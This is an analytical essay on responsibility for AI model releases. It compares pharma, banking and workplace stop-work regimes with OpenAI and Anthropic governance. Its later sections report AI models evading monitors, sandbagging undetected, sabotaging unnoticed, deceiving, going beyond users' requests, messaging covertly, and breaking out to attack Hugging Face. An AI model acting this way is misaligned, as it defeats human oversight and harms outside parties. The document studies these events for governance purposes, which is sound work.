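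Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, watched security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down in 91 percent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Most people did nothing, but a larger crowd made it more likely that someone would help. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of such camera studies, credits bystanders' success in ending fights to their coordinating.

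A release review seems closer to the intercom experiment than to a street fight. A worrying test result is more ambiguous than a fight, and a reviewer may not know whether a colleague has already raised it, while bystanders on a street can see who has stepped in. However, reviewers know each other and can talk, which may reduce the diffusion of responsibility. Diffusion should do the most damage under a veto, where a release goes ahead unless someone acts. It can also weaken joint consent if people come to treat signing as routine.

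### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

An alternative to sharing responsibility is to name one person who must sign. In the European Union, a manufacturer can't sell a batch of medicine until a *Qualified Person* certifies that its production and testing followed the law, the product's licence and good manufacturing practice. Until then, the batch must stay at the factory or in quarantine elsewhere. The role dates from 1975, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

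The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires a Qualified Person to have detailed knowledge of the steps for which she takes responsibility, and to be able to prove that she keeps her training up to date. She can't do all the checking herself, because the ingredients and factories may be spread over several continents. The annex lists 21 matters that she must make sure of but may delegate, from the source of the raw materials to the final laboratory results. Qualified Persons at different sites may also share responsibility for a batch, but only under a document that defines what each is responsible for. The one who signs at the end must still know about any departure from the approved process that could affect whether the batch complies.

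The Qualified Person's power to refuse is strong because a batch can't be released unless she certifies it. Britain's *QP Code of Practice* (2025), which three professional societies maintain, requires her to refuse when she lacks the experience to judge that type of product. She also has some discretion to approve a batch when something unexpected happened during production. She may certify it if the medicine meets its registered specifications and an investigation concludes that the effect on the batch is negligible.

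She mainly risks losing her profession. Under the British code, certifying a batch without making sure the checks took place is misconduct, even if unintentional. Her professional body can strike her off its register, and the regulator can remove her name from the manufacturer's licence. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) lets countries suspend her as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. New legislation repealing this directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), but the role survives. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* notes that the conditions for qualifying have moved to an annex but have not become much easier.

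There is little evidence on how these people decide. The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* asked nearly 1,800 members what they would do if inspectors had declared a factory in the supply chain non-compliant, and 413 replied. Of these, 44 percent would be prepared to certify the batch to avoid a shortage, and 60 percent would if patients critically needed the medicine. More than 90 percent thought they would have to contact the authorities first. The case was hypothetical, only about a quarter of members responded, and the answers do not show whether certification makes medicines safer.

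### Senior bankers

Britain applied a related idea to banks after the financial crisis. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires a bank to give each senior executive a written statement of her responsibilities and to get the regulator's approval before she starts.

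She must know enough about her area to take reasonable steps to prevent the bank from breaking the rules there. She may delegate the work, but she has to choose a suitable person and keep checking their work. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban her, but it must show that she did not take those steps. A senior manager who recklessly takes a decision that causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

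The regime gives her no new power to refuse, a major difference from the Qualified Person. She can say no within her own area as far as her job already allows, but the bank does not need her signature for each product or loan. The regime mainly settles in advance whom the regulator will question if something goes wrong.

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers then had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not obtaining enough assurance that the supplier running the new system was ready. Under the older approach he might have said he relied on what the supplier told him, but the regulator held him personally responsible for not questioning the supplier properly.

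In the Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This evidence is encouraging but weak, since the firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its own rules.

### One failed release under three designs

Suppose a developer is about to launch a model with a filter that should stop it from helping people break into computers. A tester finds that the filter fails when a user spreads a request over several messages, and describes this on page 60 of the test report. The head of testing calls it a "known limitation" in his summary. The chief executive wants to launch before a competitor and presses everyone to decide quickly. A month after the launch, criminals use the weakness to shut down computers at 30 hospitals.

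The criminals are responsible in every sense. The tester did her job of informing others, but the head of testing did his badly. Who is responsible for the decision to release depends on how the company made it.

Suppose a model was released under a joint sign-off that required the heads of security, policy, product, testing and legal affairs to agree. Each helped cause the release, because any one of them could have stopped it by not signing. But the head of security may say that she signed only for the protection of the weights, and the head of legal affairs that he signed only for the contracts. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call responsibility *fragmented* when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. If no signature covered the filter, there may be what they call a *responsibility void*, in which no one involved is responsible for the harm. A company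 can reduce both problems by stating on the form what each signature covers.

If a committee of five wrongly approved a release by majority vote, each member's excuse depends on the margin. After a 5–0 vote, each member can truthfully say that changing her own vote would have made no difference, but after a 3–2 vote, any of the three who voted yes could have stopped the release. The excuse is therefore better when more members were wrong, though it is still a poor one, because a vote can contribute to a result without being decisive. If the committee kept no record of who voted for what, and why, nobody can judge how much each member knew.

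When one person signs off on a release, it is clear whom to question. Suppose a release officer signed after reading only the summary. By Thompson's standard, not knowing about the bad result on page 60 of the full report does not excuse her, because people often play down bad results in summaries and a competent officer would check. But she is not the only person to blame. The head of testing is still responsible for the summary, and the chief executive for rushing the release.

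### What a single signature does to the signer

The case for making one person responsible is that people pay more attention when they can't leave a problem to someone else. Every student who believed she was the only witness to the seizure eventually reported it. Research on shared checking also gives some support, since people largely stopped slacking when experimenters said they would track each person's performance. A release officer who knows investigators will come to her first has a reason to read the whole document before she signs.

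An AI release officer also has a reason to refuse too often. If a model does harm, everyone will know who approved it, but if she blocks a safe model, the customers who would have benefited may never know. In the survey of Qualified Persons, many said they would risk certifying a doubtful batch so that patients could get their medicine, which suggests that this pressure does not always lead to refusal. Nearly all of them would contact the authorities first, which is sensible but would also let them share the blame. The release officer may feel less pressure to approve than they do, since few delayed models are needed as urgently as a critical medicine.

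The risk of scapegoating is greatest when the signer has less power than the people pressing her to sign. A company could appoint a middle manager as release officer, give her two days to read the evidence, and dismiss her after a disaster while the chief executive who set the deadline stays. Having the chief executive sign avoids that injustice, but Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for others who contributed. An investigation should therefore also examine the people who informed the signer and those who set the deadline.

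A signer may also come to see things as her employer does. Qualified Persons usually work for the manufacturer whose batches they certify, either as employees or under contract. Under the British code, those who face "undue pressures" can get confidential advice from their professional body. When several work at one site, they should discuss serious disagreements and take any that persist to senior management. A manufacturer could exploit such disagreements by giving a doubtful batch to the most lenient Qualified Person.

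Credit-rating agencies show how badly capture can end. Before the financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell. Thompson reports that this work brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse, and that some analysts at the agencies knew they were giving high ratings to almost worthless securities. The US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board to choose which agency rated each security, so that banks could not shop around for favorable ratings, but Congress dropped it from the final law. An AI developer could similarly let an outside body choose who tests its models, even if the developer pays for the tests.

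### One owner and several vetoes

Even an honest and attentive signer will miss things. A developer can keep the benefits of a single signature and still have other people catch the signer's mistakes if one person owns the release decision and a few others can each veto the release over a stated danger. Anyone who uses a veto must justify it in writing, and the owner cannot override it. If nobody vetoes the release, the owner still has to decide whether to sign.

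Thompson recommends something similar for governments. He concedes that it is odd to solve a problem of many hands by adding more, but the people added would have precisely defined duties and no conflicting tasks or interests. He generally prefers overseers with different functions to a hierarchy of overseers, who tend to duplicate each other's work and leave open who oversees the one at the top.

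In the hypothetical release, one person would hold the veto over misuse. That person should not be the head of testing, who would then be judging his own summary. The veto holder would be responsible for whether the filter withstood realistic attacks, and the owner would be responsible for accepting the remaining risk. If the veto holder objected, her written reasons would let others check whether she had found a serious fault or misread a test, which would make a mistaken veto easier to correct.

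When only people who object have to give reasons, staying silent is less work than objecting. Each veto holder should therefore write a short statement whether or not she objects. This turns the veto into a form of joint consent, because the release has to wait for her statement. The company should therefore name a qualified deputy for when she is away.

The owner might still treat the absence of objections as proof that the model is safe. The rules for medicines offer a possible remedy. The Qualified Person who certifies a finished batch must take account of relevant deviations, even when colleagues share responsibility for earlier steps. Similar rules could require a release owner to list the model's known faults in her own words and explain why she accepts each one. An executive might sign below the phrase "known limitation" but would probably hesitate to write that the filter fails whenever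 a user splits a request into several messages.

This arrangement depends on the veto holders having some protection against dismissal. If the chief executive can replace one of them the day after she objects, the next holder will know she is expected to state no objection.

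## Board and trustee vetoes over model releases

A chief executive can usually replace a head of safety at will, but needs other people's agreement to remove a director or trustee. That makes a board an obvious place for a veto over releases. However, most directors work part-time and learn much of what they know about a model from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a governing body in addition to the ordinary company board. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies that seek profit but also have a stated public purpose. A nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects some of the company's directors.

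### Who decides at each developer

Any board can in principle overrule or dismiss its chief executive, so the last column below lists only people outside management who have a specific power over releases.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees | Who outside management can block a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
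| Anthropic | Internal safety teams | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nobody directly, though the trust elects some directors |
| Google DeepMind | Teams that argue the model is safe enough | An internal governance body | Internal safety councils | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Management | Nobody named |
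| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Management | Nobody named |
| xAI | Not stated, though "risk owners" handle particular dangers | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody named |

OpenAI's row combines its April 2025 framework with its later agreements with two states. Anthropic's row combines the decision rule it adopted in October 2024 with later changes to its framework, up to version 3.3 (May 2026). The other four rows are based on 2025 frameworks, which the companies may have since revised. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to involve outside organisations in rewriting its framework.

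Where a developer's framework specifies who decides whether to release a model, that decision belongs to management. At Meta, even the board's general power to overrule the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is weak, because he controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who resist him.

OpenAI's internal process is the best documented. Staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges how much risk remains and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership can reject that advice, so only the board's Safety and Security Committee has a stated power to prevent the release.

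### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the internal governance that will make it follow its own framework, and to review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. The law does not specify who must make that decision, so a developer could comply by naming its chief executive as the sole decision-maker.

The European Union's code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, is more demanding. A developer that signs it must make a board committee or an independent body responsible for overseeing risk, and named executives responsible for managing it. Someone who does not also run research or product development must support and monitor the risk management, and someone else must provide assurance, for instance through audits. The developer must also give these people adequate resources. The code separates duties across the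 whole company but gives nobody a veto.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI makes one subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the Californian law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for the European code. The Irish subsidiary's directors oversee the risks "for EU purposes". A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so they seem unlikely to block a release that the parent wants.

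### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee began as an advisory body that included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who left it in 2024. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become independent, and the full board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and gives the committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.

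In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its business in return for commitments that strengthened the committee's position. Company directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The committee may require safeguards, including halting a release. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may observe all of the board's meetings.

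The committee also has a contractual "approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, according to a September assessment from the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). The assessment comes from staff of two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The campaign regarded the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so it isn't neutral, but it cites the agreements paragraph by paragraph.

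An approval right is joint consent, so every release would wait for the committee, whereas a power to halt is a veto, which works only if the committee acts in time. Kolter described a weaker power to the Associated Press, saying the committee could "request delays" until certain safeguards were in place (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which of these powers the committee has.

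OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which predates the agreements with the states, does not settle the question either. Under it, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects recommendations, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions".

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who runs the policy, decide together whether to deploy a model. They must share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they don't need either body's consent.

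The trust has since gained better access to information. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which estimate the risks from its deployed models, and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic also formally required regular briefings for the trustees.

Approving the reviewers stops the company from picking a lenient one, as banks once did when choosing credit-rating agencies, but this power falls well short of a veto. A trustee who reads an alarming review can press the directors to act, and the trust can elect different directors when seats come up. Anthropic designed the trust to eventually elect a majority of the board, which could then overrule the chief executive. But electing directors is slow when a launch is a week away. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders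 can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

OpenAI's committee has direct power over releases, while Anthropic's trust has a clearer right to independent information. Each body would be stronger if it had both.

### An early GPT-4 in India

Before this committee existed, OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before either company released them.

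In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and said the board had approved the test afterwards. The decision to run the test was therefore Microsoft's, but it is not publicly known which of its executives made it.

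OpenAI's directors learned of the lapse informally. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that an employee mentioned it to one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had brought it up.

The rule formally required joint consent, but Microsoft already had the model and could run it without any action by the Deployment Safety Board. A missing signature blocks a release only if the model can't go live without it, for example because the servers are set up not to load a model that lacks a recorded approval.

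A similar complaint came up in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

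Schizer assumed the lawyer would prove those facts, so his testimony isn't evidence for them. His reasoning still seems right. People skip a review when they already expect the model to pass, which is when a review could correct them.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, after nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. The board formally made both decisions, but it could not resist the pressure to reinstate him.

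The evidence suggests that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over a loss of trust, although people sometimes describe the dismissal as an attempt to stop a dangerous release. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired, concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Natasha McCauley, one of the four directors who dismissed him, told the court that they "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and she listed resistance to oversight and lies among their concerns.

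McCauley had joined the board believing that its nonprofit structure could withstand pressure from investors, but the structure worked only if management kept the directors informed. A board that doubts what its chief executive tells it can't judge whether a model is ready for release, even if he briefs it again, so such distrust indirectly affects safety.

The directors had clear legal authority, but they lost because OpenAI could not operate without its staff, who sided with Altman. Many of the staff held shares in the company. McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

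A narrower power to veto releases might have held up better than the power to dismiss the chief executive. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might well accept a three-week delay to one model, particularly if the directors published their reasons. Dismissal is a poor substitute for a release veto because it turns a dispute about a test result into a dispute about who runs the company.

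McCauley and one other director resigned after Altman returned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience. A failed board fight can therefore also weaken later oversight.

### Two requests for delay

Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and had at other times held up a model by asking for more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

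This is the best public evidence from any frontier developer that a board-level power over releases works. The committee asked for delays, and the company apparently complied. There is no public information on which models were delayed, for how long, or what the committee had found.

A delay that the chief executive agrees to is weak evidence of how the committee would fare in a serious dispute. If he agrees that a model needs another fortnight of tests, he would probably have accepted the same advice from an employee. The committee's authority would be tested more severely if he had read the results, thought the model was safe enough and wanted to release it before a competitor's launch. Nobody has reported such a case, which could mean that the committee's presence makes management more careful or that the committee objects only when it expects management to agree.

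A committee can informally delay a release by asking for more data. This is easier than a formal objection because nobody has to declare the model unsafe, and it leaves less of a record. If the committee's questions caused a long delay to a safe model, outsiders couldn't tell that the delay was a mistake.

### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the company's suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. It also declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

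The evidence for releasing Astra was substantial. It refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident in July to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

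Other evidence should have made a reviewer hesitate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete acts of sabotage unnoticed. No checklist would have settled how far Astra's good behaviour in tests made up for the greater difficulty of catching bad behaviour, so whoever approved the release had to judge how much risk was acceptable.

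It is not publicly known who made that judgement. Both statements use "we" throughout and name no decision-maker. Under OpenAI's rules, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation, Altman or a delegate should have decided, and the committee could have blocked the decision. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the technology site TechCrunch, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra's. This describes the committee's authority but does not show whether it voted, asked for changes or simply raised no objection.

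No government approved the release either. According to The Next Web (2026), an American executive order from June lets developers voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, and does not authorise compulsory licensing. The European Commission gained the power to evaluate models on 2 August, but can use it only if a developer's documentation is inadequate or its scientific advisers raise an alert. OpenAI did tell the White House that it planned to delay Astra, as Axios reported, but it did so voluntarily. The committee was therefore the only body outside management that could have refused this model's release.

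Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had never updated its framework to specify safeguards for the Critical level and was improvising protections for Astra. OpenAI says that it delayed parts of the model's development while it built and tested stronger safeguards, and that these satisfied the framework's aim of sufficiently minimising severe harm.

Both accounts may be accurate, since the safeguards could be good even though OpenAI chose them late. But a reviewer with a standard written months earlier can point to the requirement that a model fails to meet. Without one, the committee would have had to argue that safeguards the company had just designed and declared sufficient were not enough.

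### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

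Jain explained the decision, but who made it is not public. The announcement would have been the same if a head of safety had vetoed the launch, a chief executive had followed advice to stop it, or a committee had halted it.

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will abandon a nearly finished product over the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. It is weaker evidence about how the company would act under greater pressure. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so its customers already had a very capable new model, and dropping the next version presumably hurt the company less than dropping Astra would have.

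### Information and staff

How well a veto works depends on what its holder knows. OpenAI's 2024 rules provide for company leadership to brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and for the committee to have regular contact with the safety and security teams. Kolter can also see the safety information that goes to the company's board. All of this information comes from inside the company, so if management misunderstands a result or never hears about it, the committee probably won't hear about it.

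Not For Private Gain bases its main complaint on the July incident. Some OpenAI employees had noticed months earlier that AI agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about this or about the earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the incident, which helps with the next release but does not show whether anyone warned the committee earlier.

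Safety reports can also change after a decision. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published safety report on the model, to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A careful reader would have known that already, but if the committee worked from the earlier wording, it may have had a more reassuring account than the public got after the revision.

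Part-time directors need staff to examine such reports for them. The critics found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired several people to make grants. In September, the nonprofit still had no chief executive of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

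OpenAI could fairly reply that the company has the expertise, and that a second research laboratory inside the nonprofit would be wasteful. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit people and resources at no cost, but borrowed staff are a poor solution if they return to their old managers after the review. A committee could manage with a few staff of its own if they could read raw test results, question engineers without a manager in the room, and order new tests.

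It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has the team that produces the evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records that OpenAI says the team remains.

Two later changes address parts of the problem. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September. He had helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback while at OpenAI, and later founded a research centre on AI alignment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026), he warns of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term and offers the committee his expertise and help. He adds that his joining neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should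 judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

Christiano can follow technical evidence that most directors would have to take on trust, but adding one member does not give the committee a staff. He joined six days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so he had no vote on it. He was on the committee when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but that does not show that he played a part in the decision.

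The other change came in November, when OpenAI began letting four outside research organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessments could give the committee a second source of evidence. They would help most if the assessors reported directly to the committee before a launch, because later findings could only support withdrawing a model that had already been released.

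### Directors with two jobs

When the critics wrote, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

For directors who serve on both boards, the conflict is more practical than legal. Someone who approved a launch plan and its revenue forecast as a company director will find it awkward to block the launch days later as a member of the nonprofit's committee. But a company director must also put the mission first on safety and security questions, so both jobs impose the same duty when a model may be dangerous. OpenAI can also point out that Altman is the only manager on the board, and that the agreements require yearly training for directors who serve on both boards.

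The size of the problem depends on the committee's voting rules, which are not public. In November 2025 the committee had four members, three of whom sat on the company's board. If halting a release takes a majority, Kolter would have needed two of those three to join him. With Christiano as a fifth member, he and Kolter would need only one of the three, assuming Christiano stays off the company's board and nobody else has joined or left the committee.

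The numbers change if each release needs the committee's approval. With four members, a 2–2 tie would have blocked a release, so Kolter would have needed only one of the other three to vote with him. With five members, he and Christiano would still need one more vote. Whether the committee must approve releases or vote to block them can therefore matter as much as a new appointment.

The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's statement mentions only that board, so his appointment would meet the requirement if he has not also joined the for-profit's board.

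Directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board can still have a financial interest in a release. The nonprofit's stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion, and its grants for medicine and other causes depend on that value. The directors don't receive the money themselves, but those who want to help cure diseases have a good reason to hope that a launch succeeds, which could make them more willing to approve a doubtful model.

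### What counts as a safety decision

The committee's rights cover "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. The resulting uncertainty about the scope of the committee's power may be the most important gap in the public record. Kolter reads the words broadly, and told the Associated Press that his committee's concerns range from weapons to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

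The same wording also determines which duty applies to company directors. They must disregard shareholders' profits if a release is a safety question, but may consider them if it is an ordinary product decision. Whoever classifies the decision can therefore settle much of it in advance, perhaps without the committee hearing of it. A safer rule would treat every frontier release as a safety decision and let the committee quickly approve routine ones.

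Internal deployment is a likely gap. The committee's remit mentions both development and deployment, but its explicit power is to halt releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that only its staff use, whereas the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which California can enforce, mostly covers models available outside the company. Not For Private Gain calls the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says in the newer document that it will keep using both, and that its practices may go beyond what the law requires. That is a reasonable answer about its intentions, but some of the stricter commitments still have no legal penalty behind them.

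The committee also appears to have less say over the rules themselves than OpenAI once promised. In 2024 the company wrote that the committee would approve a new combined safety framework. Under the 2026 governance framework, the legal department oversees updates, and OpenAI presents important ones to the committee "for oversight". If the committee cannot reject these updates, management could lower the standard for a release while the committee formally keeps its veto.

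OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the contract. The agreements require a yearly public report on the company's progress towards its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026. The critics asked OpenAI to use that report to explain how the committee learns of incidents, what resources it has, and when it has delayed or halted a model. They also want confirmation that the committee's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public. OpenAI is reportedly planning that sale for 2027 or sooner, and new shareholders would have no reason to expect the veto unless someone had described it to them.

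## Authority to stop a training run

A board committee can block a release because someone has to propose it first and set a date. The committee can do little when an alert at three in the morning suggests that a model in training has started accessing systems it should not. Only the staff on call can act in time, so they need the authority to halt the run without asking permission first.

Unlike a release, which can wait while people argue about it, a training run continues during the argument, so failing to decide has the same effect as deciding to go on. A release reviewer also has a finished test report, while an engineer responding to an alert may have only a few lines from a log. By the time she understands them it may be too late, because AI agents can act quickly. On 11 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company's agents were sharing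 Hugging Face's live login credentials with each other 29 minutes after uploading a file to its site.

Stopping a training run is usually easy to undo, because developers regularly save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and the run can normally resume from the latest one. An engineer can therefore reasonably stop a run on a suspicion too weak to justify cancelling a launch.

### Factories, building sites and hospitals

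Hazardous industries have long given ordinary workers the power to stop work. The United Steelworkers, in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), define stop-work authority as a single worker's right to halt unsafe work until an investigation has dealt with the hazard to the satisfaction of the workers, the union and management. The union notes that American workplace safety law does not include this right, although many employers have adopted it.

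On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord (some plants now use a button), which lights a signal and calls the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that worker's station, usually about a minute later. If the leader hasn't cleared the problem by then, that section of the line stops. The worker doesn't have to know the cause, or even be sure that anything is wrong. Most pulls disrupt production very little, so it makes sense to pull the cord even for a loose bolt.

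American hospitals and clinics that use radioactive material must give a named person the power to stop unsafe work. Under the federal rule 10 CFR 35.24, reproduced on FindLaw, management must appoint a Radiation Safety Officer who agrees in writing to be responsible for the radiation protection programme. Management must also put her authority in writing and give her enough time, resources and "organizational freedom" to find problems, stop unsafe operations and check that problems have been corrected. She may delegate tasks but not her authority, and a qualified substitute can fill in for up to 60 days a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record-keeping rule, *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs*, requires the hospital or clinic to keep a signed copy of her agreement. Guidance for manufacturers of radioactive products, quoted in the Health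 Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?*, adds that the officer's authority to stop work must be independent.

The paperwork prevents the officer from later claiming she didn't know that stopping the work was her job, and management from claiming that she exceeded her powers. But the rule leaves a gap by not expressly requiring her consent before the work starts again.

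A developer probably needs a stop button for everyone on call, because anyone might be the first to see some problems in a training run. It probably also needs a named officer with written authority to stop the run, because other dangers take expertise to recognise.

### Whether people use the power

People who have the right to stop work do not always use it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. An article from SHRM, an association for human resources staff, lists other reasons workers give for staying silent: they are new to the job or the crew, they feel intimidated, or colleagues tell them "this is how we've always done it".

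This evidence explains why people hesitate to stop work but doesn't measure how often they stop it, and a rate would be hard to interpret anyway. An electrician who pauses to check that a circuit is dead has stopped work, but nobody records it. A site with few recorded stops may be very safe, or its workers may be afraid to speak up.

AI developers have also published a little evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training tasks for a person to review. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and a busy reviewer who sees many flags can easily believe that the next one is false. Fear of punishment seems an unlikely reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's staff faced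 a more serious version of the reviewers' decision that summer.

### OpenAI, May to July 2026

In the Hugging Face incident, several groups each knew something that would have helped the others, though accounts usually focus on what the models could do.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | The warning did not reach the people who later needed it. |
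| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. | They took the service offline, repaired it and removed the agents' access. |
| 7 July | The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
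| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity. | OpenAI began stopping active runs of the test. |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face. | OpenAI blocked the test from running at all. |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July.

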